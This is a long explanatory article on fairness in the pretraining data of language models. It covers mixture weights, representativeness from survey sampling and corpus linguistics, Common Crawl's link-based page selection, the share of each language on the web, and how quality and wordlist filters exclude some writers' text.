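# What Counts as a Fair Pretraining Data Distribution for General-Purpose Language Models

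## What is a pretraining data distribution, and whom can it treat unfairly?

A large language model is a program that takes some text and predicts what comes next. It gets most of this ability from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Developers run the model through a very large collection of text, called a corpus, and adjust its internal numbers (its parameters) so that it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word) a little better. The pretraining distribution is how likely each kind of text is to come up during this stage. Some languages, opinions and styles of writing come up far more often than others, and the developers' choices determine these proportions, whether or not anyone had fairness in mind. Researchers disagree about what would make the proportions fair when almost anyone may use the finished model for almost anything.

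### From web pages to a model

Most large corpora draw on Common Crawl, a nonprofit's free archive of crawled web pages. The archive is not a random sample of the web. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the crawler works outward from a crowdsourced list of addresses begun in 2008, and the pages it collects skew towards wikis, news sites, blogs and, above all, English.

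Developers' processing of the crawl is easiest to follow in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute published its data and its counts. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the team started with 252.6 billion documents. It used a small classifier to guess the language of each one and kept only those containing English. It also removed spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and pages full of symbols or repeated phrases. These steps removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion. Exact copies made up 67% of what remained. After the team removed these, along with near-copies and recurring boilerplate, 9.7 billion documents were left.

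These steps are common, though the details vary between developers. A comparison in *CORTEX* (2026) shows that three other large web corpora, FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC, also use language identification and remove duplicates. The effects depend heavily on the settings. Olmo 3's language check removes a page written wholly in Swahili, however good the page is. Apertus, a Swiss public project, chose instead to include many languages. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the project trained its first models on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The project also honoured site owners' requests to keep crawlers out, and applied them retroactively to older crawls.

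After cleaning, developers must decide how much to draw from each part of the pool of usable text. A part's mixture weight is its share of the training tokens. For Olmo 3, the team trained many tiny models on different mixes, used the results to predict how any mix would score on a set of test tasks, and picked the mix with the best predicted average, subject to a cap on repetition. The counts that Ettinger and colleagues give for each source show that the chosen mix differs a good deal from the pool.

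| Source | Tokens in the pool | Share of the pool | Tokens in the training mix | Mixture weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 87.4% | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 10.4% | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 1.5% | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 0.4% | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Papers with LaTeX notation | 21.4 billion | 0.2% | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
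| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 0.04% | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |

Code's share of the training data is more than four times its share of the pool, because the average code token appeared about three times in training. Developers therefore create the distribution a model learns from, and the amount of text that exists of each kind is only one of the inputs.

Pretraining on this mix, followed by two much shorter stages on more selective text, produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. For this step, the Olmo team used example answers, pairs of better and worse responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check.

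Outsiders can seldom inspect any of this. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases, all with downloadable weights. Only two disclosed enough about their mix of languages to meet the audit's criterion, and only three did so for subject domains. Some of the developers that fell short had published partial figures. Still, outsiders cannot check most mixes against any standard of fairness, and evidence about what corpora contain comes largely from open corpora.

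### What the weights do

Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, a survey of methods for choosing weights, write the distribution as a weighted sum. If p_i(x) is the probability of drawing the text x from source i, then over n sources

p(x) = w_1 p_1(x) + w_2 p_2(x) + … + w_n p_n(x),

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to one. Proportional sampling gives each source the share it has of the available text. Uniform sampling gives every source the same weight, 1/n. Both are common starting points.

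Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss under p as small as possible. Loss is a measure of how badly the model predicted the token that actually came next. The average over a mixture is the weighted average over its parts, so with a source A that supplies 95% of tokens and a source B that supplies 5%,

L = 0.95 L_A + 0.05 L_B.

If an adjustment to the model lowers the loss on A by 0.01 and raises the loss on B by 0.1, the average loss changes by 0.95 × (−0.01) + 0.05 × 0.1 = −0.0045. The training objective therefore favours the adjustment, even though B's loss rises ten times as much as A's falls. This can happen without anyone disliking B. The average would get worse only if B's loss rose more than nineteen times as much as A's fell.

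A 95/5 split is realistic. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) notes that web text supplied over 95% of the tokens for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, while knowledge-dense sources such as encyclopedias supplied less than 5%.

A model can still do well on its smaller sources. If it has capacity to spare, it can learn both A and B, since improving on one need not make it worse on the other. The weights matter when capacity or training is limited. *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) gave an early demonstration using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing among at each step. A model trained only on Yelp reviews reached a perplexity of 32 on reviews. When reviews made up 10% of the training text and news the other 90%, perplexity on reviews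 rose to 43.

Gu and colleagues found a harsher effect. They mixed invented biographies (birth dates, employers and so on) into ordinary web text at different ratios and tested whether models could recall the facts. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up a quarter of the mix or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At a 20% share, the model still scored near zero after training on each biography about 3,000 times. They argue that a model with limited capacity minimises total loss by using that capacity where it reduces loss most, which may leave none for a small source.

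These percentages don't apply directly to commercial systems. The critical share falls as models grow, and invented birth dates are a hard case because nothing else on the web helps to predict them. A dialect should suffer less, because it shares most of its grammar and vocabulary with the standard language. But the experiments do show that a source with a 5% weight can get almost none of the benefit, rather than 5% of it.

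The mixture weights set the model's defaults as well as its skills, and extra capacity does not remove the effect on defaults. If a model has fitted the mixture perfectly and is given an opening that could equally well begin a text from A or from B, it will continue in the manner of A nineteen times out of twenty.

### Whom a corpus can wrong

Research on search engines and recommender systems distinguishes the producers, subjects and consumers of content, and *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to language models. For a training corpus, these groups are the people who wrote the text, the people it is about, and the people who use the resulting model.

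Writers can have a complaint whether their work is left out or included. Ziems and colleagues note that many do not know their text is in a corpus and had no chance to consent to its use. Anthis and colleagues add that writers can lose their audience, since someone who asks a chatbot how coffee beans are roasted may get an answer extracted from websites that the person will never visit. The interests of the people written about are harder to define. For search engines, it was an open question whether a search for pictures of a "CEO" should show men and women equally or in the proportions found among chief executives where the searcher lives, and the same question is open for training text. Users need a model that understands them and gives them good answers.

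One person can be writer, subject and user at once, but what helps a community in one role does not always help it in the others. One example is African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many, though not all, Black Americans speak. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic classifier to search for it in a dozen open corpora. The classifier found it in 0.007% of documents in RedPajama and 0.0009%, or about one in 110,000, in FineWeb-Edu, a corpus filtered for educational value. Where the dialect does appear, it is often in song lyrics. In C4, a widely studied web corpus, about 12% of the documents the classifier picked out shared a run of eight tokens with hip hop lyrics.

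Suppose a speaker of the dialect asks the model about a lease or a prescription. The training data contains this person's English in verse but hardly ever in explanatory prose. Adding more lyrics would raise the dialect's share of the corpus and satisfy an audit that counted documents by variety of English. It would also include the work of songwriters who want to be in the record, but it would do little for the person asking the question.

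The people whom the text portrays might even be worse off. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers to judge samples from C4, and they rated 24.5% of the dialect texts in its filtered version as reinforcing stereotypes. That figure is uncertain, since the three agreed on this question no more than chance would predict. They also thought that 51% of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be the work of a native speaker. Some came from corporate social media accounts imitating the dialect. So adding text that resembles a community's language doesn't necessarily add writing by its members. A model can also serve users well by understanding their dialect without imitating it. Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that African American users preferred chatbots that reply in mainstream English.

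### What kind of harm

Researchers sort these harms by type. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some groups of users than for others. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that labels African American English such as "he woke af" as not English more often than equivalent sentences in standard English. A representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a stereotyped, demeaning or distorted way, for example by associating the word "Muslim" with "terrorist". An allocational harm is an unequal distribution of opportunities or resources, for instance when an employer screens résumés with a model that perpetuates old hiring inequities.

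Surveys classify these harms differently. Gallegos and colleagues count unequal performance as a form of representational harm, while Ziems and colleagues give it a separate category. The separate category is more useful for questions about training data, because the same change to the data can reduce one harm and worsen the other. For example, adding text in a dialect may improve a model's performance for speakers of that dialect but worsen how it portrays them if the text is caricature. Allocational harm is less directly tied to the corpus, because someone must first use the model in a decision, such as whom to hire. Even so, poor performance can lead to lost opportunities once people need the model to do their work.

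### The missing population

A standard way to check whether a single-task model's data are fair is to compare them with the target population, meaning the people the model is there to serve or judge. For example, if a particular court will use a tool to predict whether defendants will reoffend, the tool's developers can compare their training records with the defendants who come before that court by age, race or anything else on file. If young defendants are scarce in the records, the developers can see the gap and try to fill it.

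There is no universally accepted target population for a general-purpose model. Its users include students doing homework, professionals drafting reports, people looking for emotional support and travellers who need a translation. The target could be everyone alive, everyone online or all paying customers, and each choice would call for different proportions of languages and topics. Anthis and colleagues also point out that a text corpus doesn't list people and their characteristics, so even with an agreed population, the developer would have no such data to compare with it. They conclude that these models can't achieve general fairness.

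In 2019, Oren and colleagues described part of the difficulty when they wrote of models facing an unknown target distribution. Developers can't simply find that distribution in the usage logs, because the logs record the people who found the model worth using, and that depends in part on what the developers trained it on.

There are several competing views of what makes a pretraining distribution fair. One is that a corpus is fair when it represents some real population of texts, as a good survey sample represents a country, although "representative" has several meanings. Another is that the model should learn language as people write it, including lopsided associations, because its job is prediction. Advocates of balance would instead deliberately set the shares of social groups or languages, making them either equal or proportional to their numbers in a human population. Others judge the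 mix by its results and would adjust the weights until the model works about equally well for everyone. On a procedural view, no set of proportions is fair in itself, and fairness depends on whether the right people had a say in choosing them.

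## What would a body of text have to match to be representative?

People who call for fairer training data often ask for "representative" data. The word implies that the right proportions already exist outside the corpus, as they do in a country's population for an opinion poll, and that developers only need to measure and copy them. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, traced the word through all three fields and found no single precise meaning. The meanings they distinguish would lead to quite different corpora.

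"Representative" can mean typical. A developer who wanted a typical corpus of English would collect ordinary texts and leave out the odd ones, but someone has to decide which texts are ordinary. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, a bestselling 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana, by Helen and Robert Lynd. The Lynds wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They picked one with few Black or foreign-born residents, admitted that this was unusual for an industrial city, and left Black students' answers out of a table of schoolchildren's opinions.

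People often use "representative" to mean proportionate. If 2% of a country's people speak a dialect, then 2% of the sample should be in it. Coverage instead requires enough of every kind of text for someone to learn about that kind, so the same dialect might need 10%. Other people use "representative" to mean inclusive. They ask whether the sample includes text by members of groups that usually go unheard, and they consider text about those groups a poor substitute.

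These demands can conflict. A 2% share for the dialect is exactly proportional but may be far too little for coverage. Chasalow and Levy note that a model can work worse for small groups even when the data contain them in their true proportion.

### The miniature and the method

The proportionate sense draws heavily on survey statistics. In 1895 the Norwegian statistician Anders Nicolai Kiær told a meeting of the International Statistical Institute that a well-chosen part of a population could represent the whole. Several prominent colleagues objected, including Georg von Mayr, who thought it dangerous to replace observation with calculation. Two years later, Kiær's *The Representative Method of Statistical Surveys* described two Norwegian surveys designed to produce an "approximate miniature" of the country.

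One of these surveys covered about 80,000 adults. Its organisers used the census to set the number of forms for each county, chose districts to reflect the main industries, and told enumerators to visit rich, middling and poor households. Kiær then compared the results for men in the towns with the census. The share of workers was very close, at 52.5% in the sample and 51.5% in the census, but married men were overrepresented. They made up 60% of the men in the sample and 53% in the census, and among men aged 25 to 30 the figures were 61% and 47%. Kiær suspected that enumerators had trouble finding young single men at home.

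He still thought that if a sample matched the population on known facts, it could be trusted on unknown ones. He compared the two to a small barrel and a very large one. If samples taken from every direction show the same mixture in both barrels, a closer study of the small one should hold for the large one too. Chasalow and Levy call this hope the universal representativeness ideal. A sample that met it would match the population proportionately on every variable at once, so people could reuse it for any question. This ideal is attractive for a general-purpose corpus because the developers can't foresee what users will ask.

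In the 1920s, Italian officials were about to destroy the original forms of the 1921 census, and the statisticians Corrado Gini and Luigi Galvani wanted to save a sample for later research. They chose 29 of Italy's 214 districts so that the sample's averages on seven characteristics would match the national averages. *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (Neyman, 1934) reports that those seven averages agreed well, but the averages of other characteristics often agreed poorly. The spread of values around the averages matched even less closely, even for the seven chosen characteristics. Gini and Galvani came to doubt that the phrase "a generally representative sample" had any precise meaning.

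Neyman's answer was to apply the word to the method of sampling. On this definition, a method is representative if it lets the statistician say how accurate the results are, whatever the unknown properties of the population. From each possible sample S, the statistician computes an interval and states that the true value X lies inside it:

X_1(S) < X < X_2(S).

The method qualifies if such statements are false no more often than a rate fixed in advance, such as one time in a hundred. Stratified random sampling, in which the statistician divides the population into groups called strata and draws at random within each, meets this standard. Any one sample may still be lopsided, but the statistician knows how often to expect a bad one. A hand-picked sample like the Italian one may turn out perfect, but Neyman attributed such successes to intuition and luck.

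Web corpora are not random samples of any population larger than the archive they come from, because random sampling requires a known chance of selection for every member of the population. Nobody has a list of all English texts, and nobody knows what chance a given page had of entering Common Crawl. A developer can estimate the archive's contents very precisely by drawing pages from it at random, but those estimates don't show how the archive relates to English texts as a whole.

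Unlike pretraining, a survey can also study a small group in detail without distorting its overall results. The survey team can interview extra people from the group, then weight their answers back down when it computes the national figure. A disproportionate sample can therefore come from a representative method, as Chasalow and Levy point out. If a developer adds extra pretraining text in a small dialect, the model becomes better at the dialect but also more likely to produce it unprompted. The developer could scale down the loss on the extra text to restore the old proportions, but that would also remove much of the extra learning.

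### Why no corpus can match on everything

Chasalow and Levy argue that Kiær's ideal is impossible, partly because nobody can check every variable and partly because a full match would have to include combinations of variables.

Suppose a population's texts are divided equally among formal texts by men, formal texts by women, chats by men, and chats by women. A sample of 50 formal texts by men and 50 chats by women has the right share of texts by women and the right share of formal texts, but it contains no formal texts by women. A developer who checked gender and formality separately would not detect this problem.

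As the number of features grows, the number of possible combinations soon exceeds the number of documents in any corpus. Ten features with five possible values each give 5^10, or about 9.8 million, combinations. Fifteen give about 30.5 billion, more than three times the 9.7 billion documents that the Olmo 3 team had left after cleaning its web pages. At least two thirds of those combinations would have no document in that corpus, even if people write texts of all of those kinds.

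Chasalow and Levy describe a further problem with requiring a sample to match its population in every respect. If the population contains a perfect miniature of itself, the sample must contain a perfect miniature of itself too, and so must that miniature, and so on. The miniatures would keep shrinking until a single sentence had to represent the whole language.

They find the same impossibility in "The Congress", a story by Jorge Luis Borges about a group that tries to assemble delegates for all of humanity. One delegate could represent cattlemen, Uruguayans, men with red beards and people sitting in armchairs. The members can't settle whether another, a Norwegian woman, represents secretaries, Norwegian women or all beautiful women. In the story, only the world itself can be a perfect Congress of the World.

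Someone has to choose which variables a representative corpus must match. Chasalow and Levy distinguish two reasons for choosing a variable: it may help predict what the researcher wants to know, or it may matter socially or politically. For text, these reasons can favor different variables. A document's file format helps predict its tokens, but nobody has a grievance if PDFs are scarce. The author's religion may be much less useful for predicting tokens but matter far more socially or politically. A developer can use statistics to measure how closely a corpus matches on a variable, but not to determine which mismatches are unfair.

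### Range instead of proportion

Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, faced this choice decades before anyone trained a large language model. *Representativeness, balance and sampling*, a Lancaster University teaching unit, gives two of their definitions. Geoffrey Leech called a corpus representative if findings based on it hold for the kind of language it is supposed to represent. Douglas Biber defined representativeness as the extent to which a sample includes "the full range of variability in a ...".

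Biber's *Representativeness in Corpus Design* (1993) contains the classic case against proportional sampling of language. To build a proportional corpus, a linguist would have to follow a cross-section of people and record everything they said and wrote. Biber guessed that the result might be about 90% conversation. Linguists seldom want the accurate averages for a whole language that such a corpus would give. They want to know how a court judgment differs from a phone call, and a proportional corpus might hold hardly any court judgments. Biber also objected that frequency is a poor measure of importance, since a news broadcast written by a few people is heard by a great many. He therefore preferred to identify the different kinds of text first and take enough of each to show how it varies.

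The builders of the British National Corpus, a collection of about 100 million words compiled in the early 1990s, had to turn such principles into percentages for each kind of text. The *BNC User Reference Guide* (British National Corpus, 2007) explains that a general corpus should take account of both the language people produce and the language they receive. Few people write for publication, so published books and magazines are a poor sample of what people write. They fill most of the written part because they are a much better sample of what people read and are easier to obtain than unpublished writing.

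The compilers only partly followed readership, however. A few titles sell in enormous numbers while most sell modestly, so sampling strictly in proportion to sales would have given the corpus a very narrow range. They chose about half the books at random from a catalogue of books in print, and the rest from bestseller lists, literary prizes and library loans to meet targets for subject and medium. They also set a target of 25% for fiction and other imaginative writing, well above its share of published output, because of literature's cultural influence. Imaginative writing made up about 19% of the written words in the finished corpus.

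To collect speech, the compilers recruited 124 adults of different ages, social classes and regions, who carried tape recorders for up to a week. This sample would have missed lectures, sermons and trials, in which a few people speak and many listen, so the team collected those separately. Speech made up about 10% of the corpus because recording and transcribing it was so expensive. Everyday conversation made up 4.3% of the words, although the compilers describe it as the dominant part of the language people produce and receive. They based their targets on a mixture of principle, judgement and cost, and published them with their reasons so that others could dispute them.

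### One town, several counts

An invented town of 10,000 residents shows how much depends on what the collector counts. On an average day, each resident speaks 10,000 words, and each word reaches one listener. Eight thousand residents write 500 words of messages each, and the average message has three readers, all in the town. Ten residents are writing books and add 300 words each. Three thousand residents read 6,000 words each from books, mostly by authors from elsewhere.

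Residents therefore speak 100 million words and hear 100 million. They write 4 million words of messages and read 12 million. They write 3,000 words of books and read 18 million. A collector who counts by persons takes one sample of equal length from everyone who produces each kind of language. This gives 10,000 samples of conversation, 8,000 of messages and 10 of books.

| | By words produced | By words read or heard | By words read | By persons producing |
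|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 96.2% | 76.9% | 0% | 55.5% |
| Messages | 3.8% | 9.2% | 40% | 44.4% |
| Books | 0.003% | 13.8% | 60% | 0.06% |

Each column correctly gives the proportions for the same town on the same day, but books' share of the words read is about 20,000 times their share of the words produced. A collector who followed Biber would not have to match any column and could take a third of each kind, or any other mix with enough of all three. Web corpora match none of these counts, because most talk and private messages never reach the open web.

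Which count is fairest depends partly on what the text is for. Chasalow and Levy describe a similar problem in American farm statistics. From the 1860s, the government relied on volunteers, chosen for their good judgement, to estimate the harvests around them. These volunteers did not need to resemble other farmers. In the 1920s, after problems with accuracy, officials began asking farmers to report only on their own farms, which made it very important that those farms resembled the rest.

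A pretraining corpus uses text both as a report on the world and as an example of how people write. An encyclopedia article is included largely for what it reports, so its author need not write like anyone else. A text message is included as an example of how somebody writes. Counts by production or by persons seem more relevant if the aim is a model that understands its users. What people choose to read is a better guide for making a model whose answers are worth reading, though popularity doesn't prove accuracy.

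### Matching a variety of language

Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, offer the most developed account of what a training corpus should match. They start from the linguistic concept of a variety of language, which they define as a population of texts, including conversations and speeches as well as writing. Whether a text belongs to a variety depends on how it was produced. Dialect concerns the social background of the speakers or writers, such as their region, class or ethnicity. Register concerns the situation, so a sermon and a phone call differ in register even if the same person is speaking. Period is the span of time in which the texts were produced. Twentieth-century novels by Scottish women are one variety, and English is a far larger one. Varieties can contain smaller varieties, down to the language of a single person,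 and the borders between them can be gradual.

A corpus is a sample from some variety of language, and a model trained on it models how people use language in that variety. Grieve and colleagues call the variety that a model is meant to represent its target variety. They argue that a model is good to the extent that its corpus accurately represents the target variety, and they trace many of the failings of language models to a mismatch between corpus and target.

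A corpus can consist entirely of texts from the target variety and still represent it badly. Grieve and colleagues imagine a corpus of American English that comes mostly from highly educated, middle-class white people in big coastal cities. To represent American English better, the collector has to identify its dialects and registers and sample from each, much as Neyman sampled from strata. They expect this to reduce harm from poor quality of service, since a model trained only on American text is likely to misread a British user's "boot" (the trunk of a car) or "underground" (the subway). It should also reduce stereotyping, because groups with more text in the corpus would have more chance to portray themselves.

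The argument about service is stronger, because a model can hardly learn the British sense of "boot" from text that never uses it. The argument about stereotypes is weaker, because adding a group's own writing would dilute hostile text by outsiders without removing it. The dialect text a collector finds may also not have been written by the group, as Deas and colleagues found. Grieve and colleagues base both arguments on sociolinguistic theory and hypothetical models, so the size of either benefit is still unknown.

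Under their account, the developer must also choose the target before collecting the data. They write that every corpus represents some variety, the smallest one that contains all its texts. In *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, the linguistics blogger Sean Trott imagines a corpus of 60% Wikipedia articles, 20% news and 20% social media posts, and notes that other ratios would make it a different corpus. If developers could choose the target afterwards, they could define it as whatever mix they had collected, and every corpus would match perfectly. Requiring a match constrains developers only when the target comes from somewhere else, such as the people the model will serve.

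Even a perfect match may be objectionable. Grieve and colleagues concede that a socially balanced corpus of English would still lead a model to produce some racist text, because some English text is racist. They suggest that developers could give more weight to the language of disadvantaged groups, or of groups whose outlook a society wants to encourage. The proportions would then depend on a judgement about what society should be like rather than on accuracy.

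Chasalow and Levy give an older example of the same difficulty. In the 1880s, American life insurers paid Black customers two thirds of the standard benefit for the same premium and justified this with mortality figures. Activists replied that data from the time of slavery need not describe the future. They also argued that Black customers had a right to equal treatment even if the figures were accurate. Whether training data should copy or correct such patterns is a separate dispute.

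### A model with no single target

The obvious objection to this account is that a general-purpose model has no single target variety. A company that builds a customer-service bot can use transcripts of customer-service calls as its target. A general assistant may have to explain a will, tutor a child and write a wedding speech within the same hour. It may also have to read one variety and write another, as when a hurried question full of abbreviations calls for a careful answer in standard prose. Anthis and colleagues raised a similar problem about people, arguing that these models have no agreed target population.

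The best reply relies on the fact that broad varieties of language contain narrower ones. A target variety can be as broad as all of English, or several languages together. Grieve and colleagues propose that developers train a base model on a broad variety and then continue pretraining on text from the narrower variety needed for a particular use. The narrower variety must contain less variation than the broad one, so the adapted model should predict it more accurately. The base corpus then needs breadth, as Biber wanted, and developers can match the narrower variety closely during continued pretraining.

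They also suggest that when text in a given dialect and register is scarce, it may help to combine text in that dialect from other registers with text in that register from other dialects. The speaker of African American Language with a question about a lease would be a natural test case.

This reply partly answers the objection, because it gives developers a reason to include every variety that a later use might need, in large enough amounts for adaptation to succeed. Grieve and colleagues warn that adaptation may go badly when the base corpus severely under-represents the target variety. But this sets only a minimum for each variety and doesn't settle how to divide the rest of the corpus. That division still matters to people who use the general model without adaptation, because the model's defaults follow the most common text.

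The call for accurate representation doesn't settle the shares either, because Grieve and colleagues use it to ask for several things. They want the corpus to represent dialects "accurately", "adequately" and "equitably", and they also mention balancing text from different social groups. Suppose a country has ten dialects and 2% of its people speak one of them. An accurate share, measured by speakers, is 2%. An adequate share is enough text for the model to handle the dialect well, perhaps 5% for a small model and less for a large one. An equal share for each dialect is 10%.

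## Whose writing reaches the training data, and whose is lost?

A developer can meet a standard of representation only if it can get the text that the standard requires. Someone first has to publish that text online, a crawler has to find the page, and the developer's filters have to keep it. Losses at these stages multiply, so moderate losses at each one can produce a large loss overall. Suppose a community is half as likely as average to publish online, its pages are half as likely to be crawled, and those pages are half as likely to survive filtering. Its share of the corpus will be about an eighth of its share of the population.

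Some people's writing is missing from web crawls because they are not online. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, and that 2 billion do not. The largest gap is by country income, with 93% of people online in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. Internet use is also higher in cities than in rural areas (82% to 63%), among young people than among everyone else (86% to 74%), and among men than among women (79% to 74%).

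These are counts of users, and the gaps in who writes for the open web are probably wider. Someone with an old phone and a small data allowance can send messages all day but will find it hard to run a website. The average mobile subscription in a high-income country carries about six times as much data as one in a low-income country.

### How the crawler chooses

Common Crawl's choice of pages determines much of what reaches the training data. Filtered versions of its archive went into at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023, according to a Mozilla Foundation study that Common Crawl cites. Stefan Baack, who wrote the study, interviewed Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer in 2023. He reports in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (2024) that the crawler relied for years on lists of web addresses donated by other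 companies. Since 2017 it has chosen pages almost automatically, using a score called harmonic centrality.

The score measures how easily one can reach a domain (roughly, a website) by following links from all the others. For a domain x,

H(x) = the sum, over every other domain y, of 1/d(y, x),

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A domain that links to x directly adds 1 to the score, a domain two steps away adds 1/2, and a domain with no path to x adds nothing.

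In an invented web of 10,001 domains, 500 link directly to a newspaper and the other 9,500 are two steps away, so the newspaper scores 500 + 9,500/2 = 5,250. Elsewhere, 50 small sites run by one community all link to each other, but no outside site links to them. Each scores 49, and more links within the community can't raise that score. A single link from the newspaper to one of these sites would add thousands of points to each site's score, because every domain that can reach the newspaper could then reach all 50.

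The crawler passes a domain's score on to its pages. High-scoring domains are more likely to enter a crawl, and the crawler takes more pages from them. It also gives some priority to new addresses and to those it has not visited for a while. The ranking matters because each crawl has room for only a fraction of the addresses in the crawler's database. In August 2023 the database held 25 billion addresses, and a monthly crawl stopped at about three billion. Around half of the addresses in each crawl had appeared in an earlier one.

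Ranking pages by links helps keep out spam. Much of the web is spam, and the crawler can get stuck in networks of junk pages that link to one another. Staff told Baack that harmonic centrality resists spam better than other measures do. The director thought that a crawl ten times larger would reach further down the ranking and bring in more junk. But a community that others seldom link to looks much like junk on this measure. Baack therefore argues that the method makes pages from "digitally marginalized communities" less likely to enter the archive. Baack infers this from how the method works and did not measure how many such pages are lost.

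Staff also told Baack that the archive is not a copy of the web, although AI developers and journalists often describe it as one. The crawl engineer thought it was very small compared with the number of addresses that exist, yet "reasonably representative". But neither interviewee knew how large the web is, and the director considered it practically infinite. The organisation has since set itself a higher aim. Skrenta (2026), its executive director, writes in *Q2 2026 Update* that the dataset "should be representative of the open web" in language, community and culture.

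### How much of the web is English?

To meet that aim, the organisation would need to know which languages the web contains, but the available counts disagree. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026. *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, puts English at 22% of pages in a sample of the million most visited sites.

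The two use different units, and OBDILCI also says that older methods mishandle multilingual sites. If a hotel site has English, French, Arabic and Thai versions, a program that checks only the version it receives may record one English site, while a program that checks all four will record a site that is a quarter English. Common Crawl has the same problem, as Baack notes, because its computers are in the United States and multilingual sites tend to send visitors from there the English version.

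For each crawl, Common Crawl publishes a count of HTML pages by main language, as identified by a program that can recognise 160 languages. In the 2024 and 2025 crawls, English was the main language of a little under half of the pages. If the web is also about half English, the crawl matches it well. If OBDILCI's figure is closer to the truth, English's share of the crawl is about twice its share of the web. Common Crawl itself says that its data have "always been biased towards English content".

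Languages at the other end of the table have tiny shares. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated compilation of the table for the August 2026 crawl, lists 122 language codes with less than 0.1% of pages each. Gujarati has about 65 million native speakers, or 0.8% of humanity, but 0.0127% of the pages, about one sixtieth of a share proportional to speakers. Amharic has about 35 million native speakers and 0.0046% of the pages, about one ninetieth of a proportional share. In a crawl of two billion pages, that is roughly 250,000 pages in Gujarati and 90,000 in Amharic.

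Thousands of smaller languages do not appear in the table. According to *GlotCC* (2024), which describes a corpus for minority languages, common language detectors recognise roughly the 200 largest languages and only a few minority ones. When a page is in a language the detector was not trained on, the detector often labels it as a related language that it does cover. The page then ends up in the wrong language's corpus and is missing from its own. The detector built for GlotCC covers more than 2,000 language labels.

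Since December 2024, Common Crawl has invited speakers of languages other than English to submit web addresses. In 2026 it released a test of language detectors in 109 languages, for which volunteers labelled more than 350,000 lines of text. Submissions address the weakness of link-based ranking because a site can enter the list even if no other site links to it, but they can't help people who have no site to submit.

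### What a quality classifier measures

Besides removing spam and duplicates, many developers use a quality classifier to decide which pages to keep. To build one, they collect a set of reference texts they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles, and an equally large set of random web pages. They then fit a simple model to predict from a text's words which set it came from. The model scores each new page from 0 to 1 by how much it resembles the reference set, and the developers discard pages below a cutoff.

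The arithmetic shows what such a score means. Suppose the classifier can recognise what kind of text a page is, and nothing else. If a kind of text makes up a share r of the reference set and a share c of random web pages, a well-fitted classifier gives it the score

s = r / (r + c).

If biographies make up 20% of the reference set and 0.5% of the web, the classifier scores them at 0.2/0.205, or about 0.98. If advice from gardening forums makes up 0.1% of the reference set and 1% of the web, it scores 0.09, whether the advice is excellent or terrible. With a cutoff of 0.5, the classifier keeps only the kinds of text that are more common in the reference set than on the web. Real classifiers score text by its words, so a forum post that reads like an encyclopedia may pass the cutoff. But they still measure resemblance to the reference set, which tracks quality only to the extent that good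 web pages look like the reference texts.

Someone also has to choose the reference texts. The builders of Pile-CC, a filtered version of Common Crawl that many developers have reused, chose pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted at least three times. Baack objects that Reddit's users are a fairly homogeneous group and include members of toxic communities. The builders also set Pile-CC's cutoff to get a corpus of the size they needed, so it had little to do with quality.

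In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan and colleagues scored articles from American high school newspapers with a reconstruction of the quality filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Using school newspapers kept the type of publication and the writers' ages roughly constant while the schools' circumstances varied. Articles from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to count as high quality. The filter's scores also did not align with other plausible measures of quality, such as factual accuracy and literary acclaim.

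In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy and colleagues gathered 10.3 million "about" pages, in which people and organisations describe themselves, and extracted their interests, social roles and locations. They then applied ten quality and language filters to the sites. Some quality classifiers in effect filtered by topic, and English language detectors missed English from some parts of the world. Either kind of filter can therefore exclude a writer, whether for an unfamiliar subject or an unfamiliar way of writing English.

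### Filters meant to reduce harm

Developers use other filters to remove pornography, hate speech and insults. The best-known example is the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". When Google built C4 in 2019, it removed any page that contained a word on this list. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that this rule disproportionately removed text in African American English, and that it also removed inoffensive pages about gay and lesbian people.

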